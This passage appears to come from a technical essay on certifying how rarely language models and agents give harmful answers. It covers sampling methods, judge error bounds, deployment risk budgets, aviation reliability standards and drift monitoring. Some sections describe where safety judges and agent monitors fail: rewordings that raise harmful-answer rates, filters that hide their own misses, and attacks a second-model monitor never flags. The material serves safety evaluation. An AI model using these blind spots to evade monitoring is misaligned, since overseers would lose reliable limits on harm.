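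The last column counts a request the same whether one of its 10,000 answers was harmful or 5,000 were, so it does not show how often the models give harmful answers. False alarms can also inflate it. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. False alarms are unlikely to explain most of the 74 per cent, though, because the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9 per cent of requests for Olmo-3-7B.

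Even if all 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests had been harmless, some risk could have remained. By Boole's inequality, bounds on the probability of a harmful answer hold for every request at once, with 95 per cent confidence overall, if each is computed at a confidence of 1 − 0.05/313. With n harmless answers per request, each bound is about 8.7/n. For n = 10,000 that is about one in 1,100, and the test takes more than three million answers per model.

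### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from a second model that gives harmful answers more often. If p is the probability of an answer under the original model and q its probability under the second, the estimate from k answers x₁, …, xₖ is

Q̂(c) = (1/k) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ|c)/q(xᵢ|c)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. An answer that the second model gives 50 times as often as the original therefore counts for only a fiftieth. The estimate is correct on average if the second model's support includes every harmful answer in the original's support.

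For the agent near the edge, an ideal second policy swaps the two probabilities, so that the agent steps towards the edge with probability 3/4. Under this policy, the agent always falls eventually, after taking ten more steps towards the edge than away from it. Each step towards the edge multiplies the weight by (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, and each step away multiplies it by 3, so the final weight is always 3⁻¹⁰. A single simulated episode therefore gives the exact risk of 1/59,049. Ordinary sampling would need about 59,000 episodes on average to see one fall.

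Language models have no such shortcut, so Angell and colleagues build an approximate one. Like Nazeri and colleagues, they find a direction in the model's activations associated with harm, but they then partly remove it. The resulting model refuses less often. To keep it close to the original, they mix the two models' token probabilities, and can also switch back to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

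The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95 per cent of the time. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it did not test the method on the rarest harms. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², far too low to check by ordinary sampling.

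Importance sampling gives an estimate and not a guaranteed bound, because the second model may rarely produce some kinds of harm. Suppose a model gives two kinds of harmful answer, with these probabilities:

| Kind of harmful answer | Original model | Second model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| B | 0.0009 | 0.000001 | 900 |

The true risk is 0.001. If each test draws 500 samples from the second model, kind B appears in only about one test in 2,000. In the others, the estimate is close to 0.0001, a tenth of the true risk, and the samples vary so little that the standard error is under 5 per cent of the estimate. The method is still right on average because when kind B does appear, the estimate is about 1.8, which is impossible for a probability.

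A guaranteed bound would require a limit on the importance weights. Mixing in the original model with a share α at every token limits the importance weight of a T-token answer to (1/α)ᵀ. With α = 0.5 and 100 tokens, this limit is about 10³⁰, which would make the bound useless. The method also requires access to the model's parameters to alter its activations, and for a closed model normally only the developer has that access.

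### Subset simulation over prompts

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's responses. They search for prompts that make a model produce extremely long or repetitive output, which wastes computing power. Their method, subset simulation, splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are increasingly extreme events, each contained in the one before, then

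P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) · P(F₂|F₁) · … · P(Fₘ|Fₘ₋₁)

The program starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest responses. It makes small random changes to these to produce 1,000 prompts for the next round, accepting a change only if the new response is at least as long as the shortest of the 100. Each round multiplies the probability estimate by 0.1, until at least a tenth of a set reaches the target length.

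For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the successive lengths were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and 23.3 per cent of the last set reached the target of 6,000. The estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.233, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁴. This estimate took 3,700 evaluations. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such response on average in the same number. At high effort, the probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting it was 1.3 × 10⁻², after 1,900 evaluations. Some open models reached the target so often that 200 evaluations were enough.

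Length suits this method because length rises gradually, so the program can measure which prompts are closer to the target. A judge that labels answers only as harmful or harmless doesn't provide that information, so measuring harm this way would require a graded score.

The prompts are also artificial. The program turns random numbers into 40-token sequences using the vocabulary of a small separate model. Replacing that model changed some probabilities by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the estimate fell from 0.545 to 0.0093. Eshra and colleagues say their results do not estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

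In four comparisons, the average of five runs fell within the 95 per cent interval from ordinary sampling. The paper does not claim that its estimates are accurate for events much rarer than those it could check this way. The prompts in each set are not independent, because they descend from only 100 others, so the Clopper-Pearson bound does not apply to them.

### Very high reliability

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply importance sampling to the choice of prompt. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999 per cent, or at most one failure in 100,000. They varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. They had the model answer each version several times and scored the majority answer.

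The failures were very unevenly spread. In one problem about juggling balls, the model gpt-oss-20b made 82 per cent of its errors when one fraction in the problem was 2/7. The researchers' program learns which values cause failures, draws those values more often, and weights the results to correct for the extra draws.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a majority vote over 16 answers, on a problem where most failures involved the number 35. With a vote over four answers, the saving on the same problem was only a factor of 1.06. Most of the other savings were between 1 and 10. Majority voting removes occasional errors and leaves the systematic ones, which are easier to target. But it also creates a different policy, so the measured failure rate does not apply to a system that gives its first answer.

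Kim and colleagues draw a fixed share λ of the prompts from the original distribution, which limits every weight to 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, for example, no weight exceeds 10. This limit makes a guaranteed bound possible, but they instead use a normal approximation for their 99 per cent intervals. They report savings only for settings in which these intervals contained the true failure rate in about 99 per cent of repeated trials. They checked this against a reference rate calculated from a billion resampled results, which an evaluator who does not yet know the failure rate cannot do.

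If the program finds no failures, it has nothing to learn from and keeps sampling evenly. The reported bound for models that made no errors in a million trials is therefore the Clopper-Pearson bound, 5.3 in a million. This is higher than the 4.6 in the table above because half of the permitted error in a two-sided interval goes to its lower end. These models are small and were tested on easy problems with known answers, whereas for harmful text even deciding what counts as a failure is difficult.

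### Certificates that depend on a judge

Like everything so far, *C-SafeGen* bounds the rate at which a judge flags answers. It computes two upper bounds from a sample of its guardrail model's scores and uses the smaller one. If every score were zero, the result would be 1 − β^(1/n), the same as for clean samples. The formula has the advantage of also accepting scores between 0 and 1.

The proof limits the average score, although the theorem's wording suggests a limit on each answer's score. An average of 0.1 could mean that every answer scores 0.1, or that one answer in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0. In one experiment, *C-SafeGen* certifies settings for a risk limit of 0.10. About 30 answers that all score zero would be enough to certify that limit.

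An evaluator can't say anything about actual harm without knowing how often the judge is wrong. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) proves upper limits on this error rate. The judge is an existing guardrail model with a small addition trained on labelled examples. As in scenario optimization, a more flexible judge needs more data, which a PAC-Bayes bound expresses as a penalty for complexity.

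The penalty comes from Boole's inequality. A program can describe at most 2ᵇ additions in b bits, and a bound that holds for all of them at once also holds for whichever one the training produces. Requiring the bound to hold for all of them replaces ln(1/β) with roughly ln(1/β) + b · ln 2, so shorter descriptions give tighter bounds. Lamb and colleagues compress one addition to 80 bits. Ordinary fine-tuning produces additions of 0.8 million to 28 million bits, for which the upper bound on the error rate is 100 per cent even with 300,000 examples.

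With that many examples, the compressed judges had certified error rates of 16.9 to 22.6 per cent, depending on the model. An 80-bit description adds only about one percentage point to the certified rate, so most of that rate comes from mistakes the judges actually made. On new examples, their error rates were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of judges with ordinary fine-tuning.

An overall error rate combines false alarms with missed harm. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a judge that labels everything harmless has an error rate of only 0.01 per cent but misses all the harm. Let r be the true share of harmful answers, q the share the judge flags, e its overall error rate, and m its miss rate, the share of harmful answers it labels harmless. Then

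r ≤ q + e and r ≤ q/(1 − m)

Suppose the judge flags none of three million answers, so q is at most one in a million. If we know only that e is at most 0.169, the first formula limits the true risk to about 17 per cent. If we know that m is 0.2, the second limits it to 1.25 in a million. A miss rate 200,000 times larger than the certified risk therefore raises the limit by only a quarter, provided that rate is correct for the harmful answers this model actually gives.

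That condition fails if the developer has already used the same judge as a filter. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer one time in 1,000, and the filter replaces every answer the judge flags with a refusal. The judge misses 20 per cent of the harmful answers, so users still receive a harmful answer one time in 5,000. The judge labels all of these harmless, so it misses 100 per cent of the remaining harm. In a test of three million answers, about 600 are harmful and the judge flags none. The certificate gives a limit of one in a million, but the true risk is 200 times higher. Drawing more samples would lower the limit further below the true risk.

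A judge with different weaknesses might catch some of the 600. People could also read a random sample of the answers, but even if they read 3,000 and found them all harmless, that would only bound the rate of harmful answers at one in 1,000. False alarms are easier to deal with. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 10,000 would flag about 300 of the three million, few enough for people to check by hand.

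The evaluator must also decide which failures matter, because a count of harmful answers alone would leave out others. At temperature 0, about 14 per cent of answers from Gemma 3N, one of Broadwater's models, failed to refuse a request but were not classed as harmful. About 6 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's answers were gibberish.

### When the certificate stops applying

A bound on the average risk may stop holding when users send different prompts, though the risk can at most double if no prompt becomes more than twice as common. No such limit exists for prompts that were not in the original distribution, and small changes in wording can greatly affect the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B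 would give a harmful answer from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28. For another request, it raised the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B from zero to 0.14.

Changing the temperature creates a new policy, and the effect on risk is hard to predict. Broadwater found that the failure rate of Gemma 3N rose from 5.5 per cent at temperature 0 to 7.6 per cent at temperature 1, while that of GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 8 per cent at temperature 0 to about 3 per cent at temperature 0.8. When the agent near the edge uses its softmax policy, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 increases its risk from about one in 60,000 to one in 9,600.

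A new model version also invalidates the certificate, even if the developer made the change to improve safety. Lamb and colleagues require a new calculation for their judges whenever the monitored model, its decoding settings, its system prompt or the distribution of prompts changes. To keep a limit of one in a million on harmful answers, the developer needs another three million clean samples for each new version. The developer can reuse the old answers by weighting each one by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one. But this is importance sampling again, which can miss any harmful answer that the old version almost never gave.

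## From the risk of one episode to the risk of a deployment

An agent that falls in one episode out of 59,049 looks very safe in a single episode, but over 59,049 episodes it will probably fall at least once. Someone certifying a whole deployment can start from a risk budget, the total probability of failure they accept over a stated period, and work out how much of it each episode may use.

### Adding up the episodes

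If each of N episodes fails with probability p, independently of the others, they all stay safe with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For small p,

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

Butler and Finelli derive this formula for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them on a ten-hour flight. Keeping the risk for the flight to one in a billion requires a risk per input of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

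Boole's inequality gives the simpler upper limit Np, which does not require independence. For 59,049 episodes from x = 10, the first formula gives 63 per cent and Boole's inequality gives 100 per cent. The two almost agree when the total risk is small. When Np is 1 per cent, for example, the first formula gives 0.995 per cent, so a developer who allows only a small total risk can add up the risks of the episodes and get nearly the same result.

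To keep the total risk over 59,049 episodes to 1 per cent, the agent must start further from the edge. From x = 14 the total is at most 1/81, or 1.2 per cent, which is slightly too high. From x = 15 it is at most 1/243, or 0.4 per cent. Five extra steps are enough because each one divides the risk by three.

A language model has no such distance to increase, so its developer usually has to rely on tests. A risk budget of 1 per cent over a billion queries allows a risk of 10⁻¹¹ per query. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes 300 billion answers without a failure, or about 540 trillion tokens at 1,800 tokens per answer. The test needs 300 times as many queries as the deployment, whatever the deployment's size.

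Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about aircraft. A computer with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure per ten-hour flight fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours. The wait for a single failure would be more than a million years with one computer and 114 years with 10,000 of them. They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system received one input a month and a test took a tenth of a second, the million-year wait would shrink to 16 days. The exception doesn't apply to a busy chatbot, because a test answer takes at least as much computing as a real one.

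### When one fault affects every episode

All copies of a model have the same weights, so their failures may have a common cause. In the extreme case, a hidden fault is present with probability p and makes every episode fail, and without it none fail. The probability of at least one failure is then p, however many episodes there are, but the probability that they all fail is also p.

The following table compares three deployments of a million episodes, each with an average risk of one in a million per episode. The last column gives the average number of failures in the worst 0.01 per cent of such deployments.

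| Cause of the failures | Chance of any failure | Expected failures | Average in the worst 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every episode fails independently with probability one in a million | 63% | 1 | 7 |
| One model version in 10,000 fails in 1% of its episodes, and the others never fail | 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 |
| One model version in a million always fails, and the others never fail | 0.0001% | 1 | 10,000 |

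A budget for the probability of at least one failure makes the last deployment look safest, although its only possible bad outcome is a million failures. Such a budget suits harms so grave that a second failure would add little to the first. The expected number of failures, which equals Np whether or not the episodes are independent, suits harms that add up, such as mistaken refunds. The average over the worst cases, which risk analysts call conditional value at risk, suits harms that are worse when they happen together. For example, a city can cope with one stalled driverless car more easily than with a thousand at the same moment.

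Common causes of failure also weaken backup systems. Suppose a harmful answer reaches the user only if two filters both miss it, and each filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the misses are independent, one harmful answer in a million gets through, but if both filters miss the same answers, one in 1,000 does. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why programs written by separate teams tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too. In experiments, using several programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures were independent.

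Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent when failure rates are very low. A tester needs about three million harmful answers to confirm that two filters together miss only one in a million, as many as for testing the pair as a single filter.

Assuming independence can also make an estimate too cautious. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three layers of checks for agents: one for whether the plan is permitted, one for whether the surroundings are suitable, and one for the physical movement. Each layer covers a different danger, so the system is safe only if all three do their job. If they do so with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

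P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If each of the three layers is safe with probability 0.99, the system is safe with probability at least 0.97. The probability is 0.9703 if the layers fail independently and 0.99 if they always fail together. Layers that rely on the same language model can fail together, and in this design that makes the 0.97 bound too pessimistic.

### Deployments with no fixed end

Many services have no planned end date. If the risk per episode stays constant and the episodes are independent, the probability of at least one failure approaches 1 as the service keeps running. Suppose a service answers a billion queries a day, with a risk of 10⁻¹¹ per query. It reaches a total risk limit of 1 per cent in one day, and the probability that it has failed at least once within 100 days is 63 per cent.

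A budget can last forever if the risk of successive episodes shrinks fast enough. For a total budget Δ, the developer can allow the kth episode a risk of

δₖ = Δ / (k(k + 1))

These limits add up to Δ, because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the terms except the first cancel. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one episode fails is then at most Δ.

The agent near the edge can easily follow this schedule. With Δ = 1 per cent, it can start its first episode at x = 5, its thousandth at x = 17, its millionth at x = 30 and its billionth at x = 42.

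Evidence for such a schedule is much harder to get. After k clean episodes, the 3/n rule supports a limit of about 3/k on the risk of the next one. These limits shrink too slowly to have a finite total, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without end. Clean episodes alone therefore cannot justify the schedule, so the developer has to keep improving the system or find a proof.

Developers could also divide the budget among model versions, giving the first version half of it, the second a quarter, and so on. With a total of 1 per cent, the tenth version gets about 0.001 per cent. If that version answers a billion queries, its limit is about 10⁻¹⁴ per query, and showing that it meets this limit would take about 300 trillion tests without a failure. The confidence levels need a schedule as well, because if each version's certificate has a 5 per cent chance of being false, a long series will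 probably include a false one.

A simpler option is a risk budget that renews, such as 1 per cent a year. This works as long as the claim includes the period, since a constant risk of 1 per cent a year amounts to a 39 per cent risk over 50 years.

The developer can set each episode's share of the risk budget during deployment, provided that a certificate V bounds the risk from every start state, whatever happened in earlier episodes. The software starts an episode only if at least V(start) of the budget remains, and then subtracts that amount. The probability of any failure is at most the expected total subtracted, which never exceeds the budget. For the agent near the edge, a budget of 1 per cent allows 590 episodes from x = 10, 143,489 from x = 15, or any mixture whose values of V add up to no more than 1 per cent.

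### What clean tests imply about future episodes

The 3/n rule limits p but does not give the probability that a deployment will stay clean. For that, the evaluator needs a prior, a distribution that describes what they believe about p before the test. With a uniform prior, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n clean tests, the probability that the next N episodes are all clean is

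∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᴺ dp / ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

After 1,000 clean tests, the probability that the next episode is clean is 99.9 per cent. The probability that the next 1,000 are all clean is 50 per cent, and for the next million it is 0.1 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of a clean deployment, the evaluator needs about 99 times as many tests as there will be episodes, or 99 billion tests for a billion episodes.

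Littlewood and Strigini derive the equivalent result for continuous operation. After t failure-free hours, an observer with no prior knowledge should assign a probability of 1/2 to another t failure-free hours. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must therefore see a billion of them first. A good record of earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, then by the same reasoning the probability that the next one is sufficiently reliable is 11/12, or 92 per cent.

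Finding and fixing faults does not close the gap either. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, reaching a mean time between failures of 289 units took 22 times that long in testing, and reaching 1,054 units took 70 times that long. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend for another program to the standard for aircraft and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

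A uniform prior assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, argue that this is too pessimistic for simple software that its makers have checked thoroughly or proved correct. They give perfection a positive prior probability P₀. Since perfect software never fails, the probability that all future episodes are clean is at least P₀, however many there are.

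Clean tests raise this figure. If imperfect software fails with probability q per episode, the probability of N more clean episodes after n clean tests is

[P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᴺ] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Because q is unknown, Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the lowest probability of a deployment without failures. This value lies between the extremes, because software that always fails would fail the first test, and software that almost never fails would be unlikely to fail in deployment. In this worst case, with P₀ = 0.5, a deployment as long as the test has an 83 per cent probability of having no failures, compared with 50 per cent under the uniform prior. With P₀ = 0.9, the probability is 97 per cent. For much longer deployments, the guaranteed probability falls towards P₀.

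A high P₀ is not enough on its own. Strigini and Povyakalo consider aircraft software that has a 90 per cent probability of being perfect but, if it is not perfect, fails on 1 per cent of flights. They expect most people to reject it, and recommend also collecting evidence that any remaining faults would cause failures only rarely.

A language model that samples without truncation can produce any text, so P₀ for "no harmful text" should be zero. For a token mask that blocks a fixed list of phrases, P₀ is the probability that its program has no bug. For everything else, developers can use a weaker idea from Strigini and Povyakalo and let P₀ be the prior probability that the risk per episode is at most some tiny number r. N episodes are then clean with probability at least P₀(1 − r)ᴺ. For a billion queries, r = 10⁻¹² lowers this bound by 0.1 per cent, but r = 10⁻⁹ lowers it by 63 per cent.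 It is difficult to find evidence for such a small r without running the billions of tests that the method is meant to avoid.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

The calculations so far use only whether each test failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability p(x), the probability that an answer to prompt x shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with p(x) = 0.001 and one with p(x) = 10⁻⁹ would both probably pass a test with one answer, but the first is much more worrying. If a deployment receives prompts x₁ to xₙ and gives one answer to each, the probability of at least one bad answer is

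1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ))

Much of this risk often comes from a few prompts with very high elicitation probabilities, which a small test is unlikely to include. Jones and colleagues forecast them with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ(x) = −ln(−ln p(x))

For many distributions, the share of prompts with a score above ψ falls roughly exponentially when ψ is large, so its logarithm is close to a straight line aψ + b. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score that only one prompt in n exceeds is then

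ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

where a is negative. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. This reduces −ln p from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 2/3. The forecast for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 is then about 0.002, and for the riskiest in 100,000 about 0.017.

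In their main experiments, the researchers used a language model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute from token probabilities without sampling any answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

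The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time for forecasts of misuse from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error across all the forecasts was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so the 28 per cent that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250.

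The method underestimated the highest probability in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. When they used 1,000 prompts, forecasts of the probability of at least one bad answer in 10,000 to 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that suggests useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. Forecasts of whether any prompt would produce answers with the keyword more than half the time were right in 75 per cent of cases.

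These forecasts are useful for deciding which risks to examine first, but they are not upper bounds. They have no stated confidence level, rely on ten prompts, and assume that the line continues. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trick that always works. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of including no such prompt, in which case the ten highest scores would not reflect the trick at all. A deployment of 100,000 prompts would include about ten prompts that contain it.

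Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. They point out that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model and that users may find new applications. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion queries requires six. They suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, when real prompts are available.

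### Budgets inside an agent's workflow

An agent that works unattended can go through many rounds of finding work, doing it and saving the results before anyone looks. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that a safeguard that stops 95 per cent of attacks in one round has a 51 per cent chance of failing at least once in 14 rounds, if the rounds are independent. Their system, LoopHarness, keeps a record of suspicious events across rounds and limits how many irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions, the agent may take without proper authority.

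LoopHarness treats two kinds of unauthorized action differently. Fixed rules recognise some of them, for instance because a permission is missing. The system counts these and stops the agent when the count reaches a budget B. If a round can contain up to m irreversible actions, a few more may happen before the next check, so the total is at most B + m − 1. Other unauthorized actions satisfy all the rules, and only a second language model can detect them. If it flags each round that contains such an action with probability at least δ, and every flag stops the agent, there are on average at most 1/δ such rounds. Altogether,

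E[unauthorized irreversible actions] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ

With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the limit is eight actions, however many rounds the agent runs. The theorem assumes that every irreversible action passes through one checkpoint and that no restart or attack can lower the count. It also assumes that δ is positive against every attack. If an attacker finds an action that the second model never flags, δ is zero and there is no limit.

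The bound is always at least two actions, because B and m are at least 1 and δ is at most 1. A bound that high may be acceptable for small refunds, but it cannot support a 1 per cent limit on the chance of a disaster. The budget also covers only one run of the agent, so a company that starts 1,000 runs has to multiply the limit by 1,000.

In tests on held-out tasks, attacks on an agent with ordinary safeguards succeeded in 2.9 per cent of five-round runs, 6.2 per cent of ten-round runs and 6.2 per cent of twenty-round runs. If the rounds were independent and equally risky, the five-round rate would imply 5.7 per cent for ten rounds and 11 per cent for twenty, so the formula fitted well at ten rounds but overestimated the risk at twenty. With LoopHarness, none of the 485 attacks at each length succeeded. These attacks used only 97 basic tasks, so the 3/n rule, with n = 97, would give an upper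 bound of about 3 per cent on the success rate for new tasks of the same kind.

In a separate suite of 1,000 attacks, LoopHarness reduced the attacks' success rate from 88–98 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the agent still completed 97 per cent of the target tasks in runs without an attack. Each type of attack in this suite targeted one of LoopHarness's own components, so the result shows that those components work but gives little information about other attacks. LoopHarness also has no safe way to clear a serious warning, and in a test of this limitation no run completed all its tasks.

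*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) budgets a cost instead of a number of actions. Its method, TAS, gives each workflow a budget, and about 20 units worked well in the experiments. Before each step, TAS samples several possible outcomes of the proposed action, and a scoring program based on rules and a language model gives each outcome a cost. TAS then averages the highest costs, giving the most weight to the worst. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the action and tries another. After about three failed attempts, it ends the workflow with a fixed safe response.

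Across four language models, TAS reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's request from 77 to 45 per cent. For those hidden in material the agent retrieved, the rate fell from 49 to 30 per cent. Performance without attacks stayed about the same. When the researchers removed the budget but kept the rest of the method, attacks through the user's request succeeded 86 per cent of the time, so the reduction depended on the budget.

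The units of this budget have no fixed relation to probability, and an attack success rate of 45 per cent is far above any level that a certificate would normally allow. Sampling can also miss the rare outcomes the method is supposed to control. If one outcome in 1,000 is disastrous, 20 samples will miss it 98 per cent of the time. The agent may then take the action and exceed the remaining budget.

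### Limits per flight hour

Aviation has long experience with risk limits for large fleets. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) describes design principles for making catastrophic failures "extremely improbable". It warns that one principle, such as having a backup, is seldom adequate alone. It also tells designers to assume further failures on the same flight unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable, so they cannot simply assume that failures are independent. The current version, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a method for calculating the "average probability per flight hour".

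The usual limit for catastrophic aircraft failures is one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this figure to a goal of less than one accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate what a limit of one failure per billion flight hours means for a fleet. If 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, or roughly 100 million flight hours in total, the probability of at least one failure of a given kind is about 0.1. A chatbot that answers a billion queries a day reaches 100 million queries in less than two and a half hours. If its risk of failure were one in a billion per query, it would have the same probability of failing in that time as the fleet has in 30 years.

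An average per hour can also hide when the danger occurs. Littlewood and Strigini note that failures of flight controls are most likely during take-off and landing, so a limit per flight may be more sensible. For language models, a limit per query has a further weakness, because a developer whose agent splits the same task into twice as many queries halves the risk per query without making anyone safer. A limit on the total risk of a deployment avoids this problem.

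Aviation's risk figure of one in a billion did not cover software faults when Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993. The industry's software guidelines set no numerical limit for these faults because no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. Instead, the guidelines relied on good development practice and documentation. British guidance for nuclear plants did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms.

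### Who holds the budget

Suppose 1,000 companies build products on the same model, and each accepts a 1 per cent chance of a disaster in its own deployment. No single company can see the combined risk. If the disasters are independent, at least one is almost certain, and the expected number is ten. If they all come from the same fault in the model, the chance of any disaster is only 1 per cent, but it would affect all 1,000 products.

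The aviation rules distinguish between one aircraft and all aircraft of a type. According to Sassofia (2024), a company that trains aviation staff, an "extremely remote" failure is not expected in the life of any one aircraft but may happen a few times across the type. An "extremely improbable" failure is not expected in the whole life of all aircraft of the type. The limit for catastrophic failures therefore applies to the type, however many airlines fly it.

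The same reasoning suggests that a model's developer should hold the budget for the most serious failures, because the developer can count queries from all customers and change or withdraw the model. Companies that use the model can hold budgets for smaller harms that depend on their own products, such as wrong payments. Neither budget protects a particular user, who needs a separate limit on the risk per prompt or per person.

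Dividing the developer's risk budget equally among customers would be wasteful. With a total of 1 per cent, each of 1,000 customers would get 0.001 per cent, even if ten of them sent nearly all the queries. With a shared ledger, more of the budget can go to the customers who need it. Copies that run at the same time must then reserve their share before they start, or together they could exceed the budget.

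Developers who publish a model's weights cannot keep such a ledger, because they cannot count the episodes or stop copies of the model from running. They could assume a maximum number of episodes, but nobody would enforce that limit. A guarantee that holds for any number of episodes, such as one from a token mask, would make counting unnecessary, but anyone who runs the model can remove the mask.

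## Watching whether the certificate still holds

A certificate's assumptions may no longer match the system in use after the floor gets wet, users start sending different prompts or the developer replaces the model, even though the proof is still correct.

For example, suppose the agent near the edge moves onto the slippery floor without its operator noticing. The risk of a fall then rises from one in 59,049 to about one in 4,800. An operator who counted falls would wait about 4,800 episodes for the first one. An operator who tracked the direction of each step would detect the change much sooner, because 30 per cent of steps now go towards the edge instead of 25 per cent.

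An operator can detect some changes without statistics. Before each episode, software can compare the model version, temperature, truncation and system prompt with those in the certificate. Giacobbe and colleagues point out that fixed limits on V are also easy to monitor. If V must not exceed 0.001 at any start state, one start with a higher value is enough to raise an alarm. The condition on the expected next value is harder to monitor, because V often rises by chance even when the certificate is valid.

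### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm one time in 20 if the operator fixes the sample size in advance and runs the test once. With 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Repeated tests on one growing sample share data, so the probability rises more slowly, but it still approaches 100 per cent if the testing never stops.

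*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often a common monitoring practice raises false alarms on streams of 1,200 chatbot answers. The practice compares a judge's recent scores with human labels and reruns the test after every new score. When nothing had changed, it still raised an alarm on 75 per cent of the streams in one data set and 67 per cent in another.

An e-process is a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis. It starts at one, and if the hypothesis is true, the score's expected value is at most one whenever the operator decides to stop. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale starting at one ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. An operator who accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm can therefore check the score after every step, for as long as the system runs, and raise the alarm when it reaches 20.

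### Betting against a certificate

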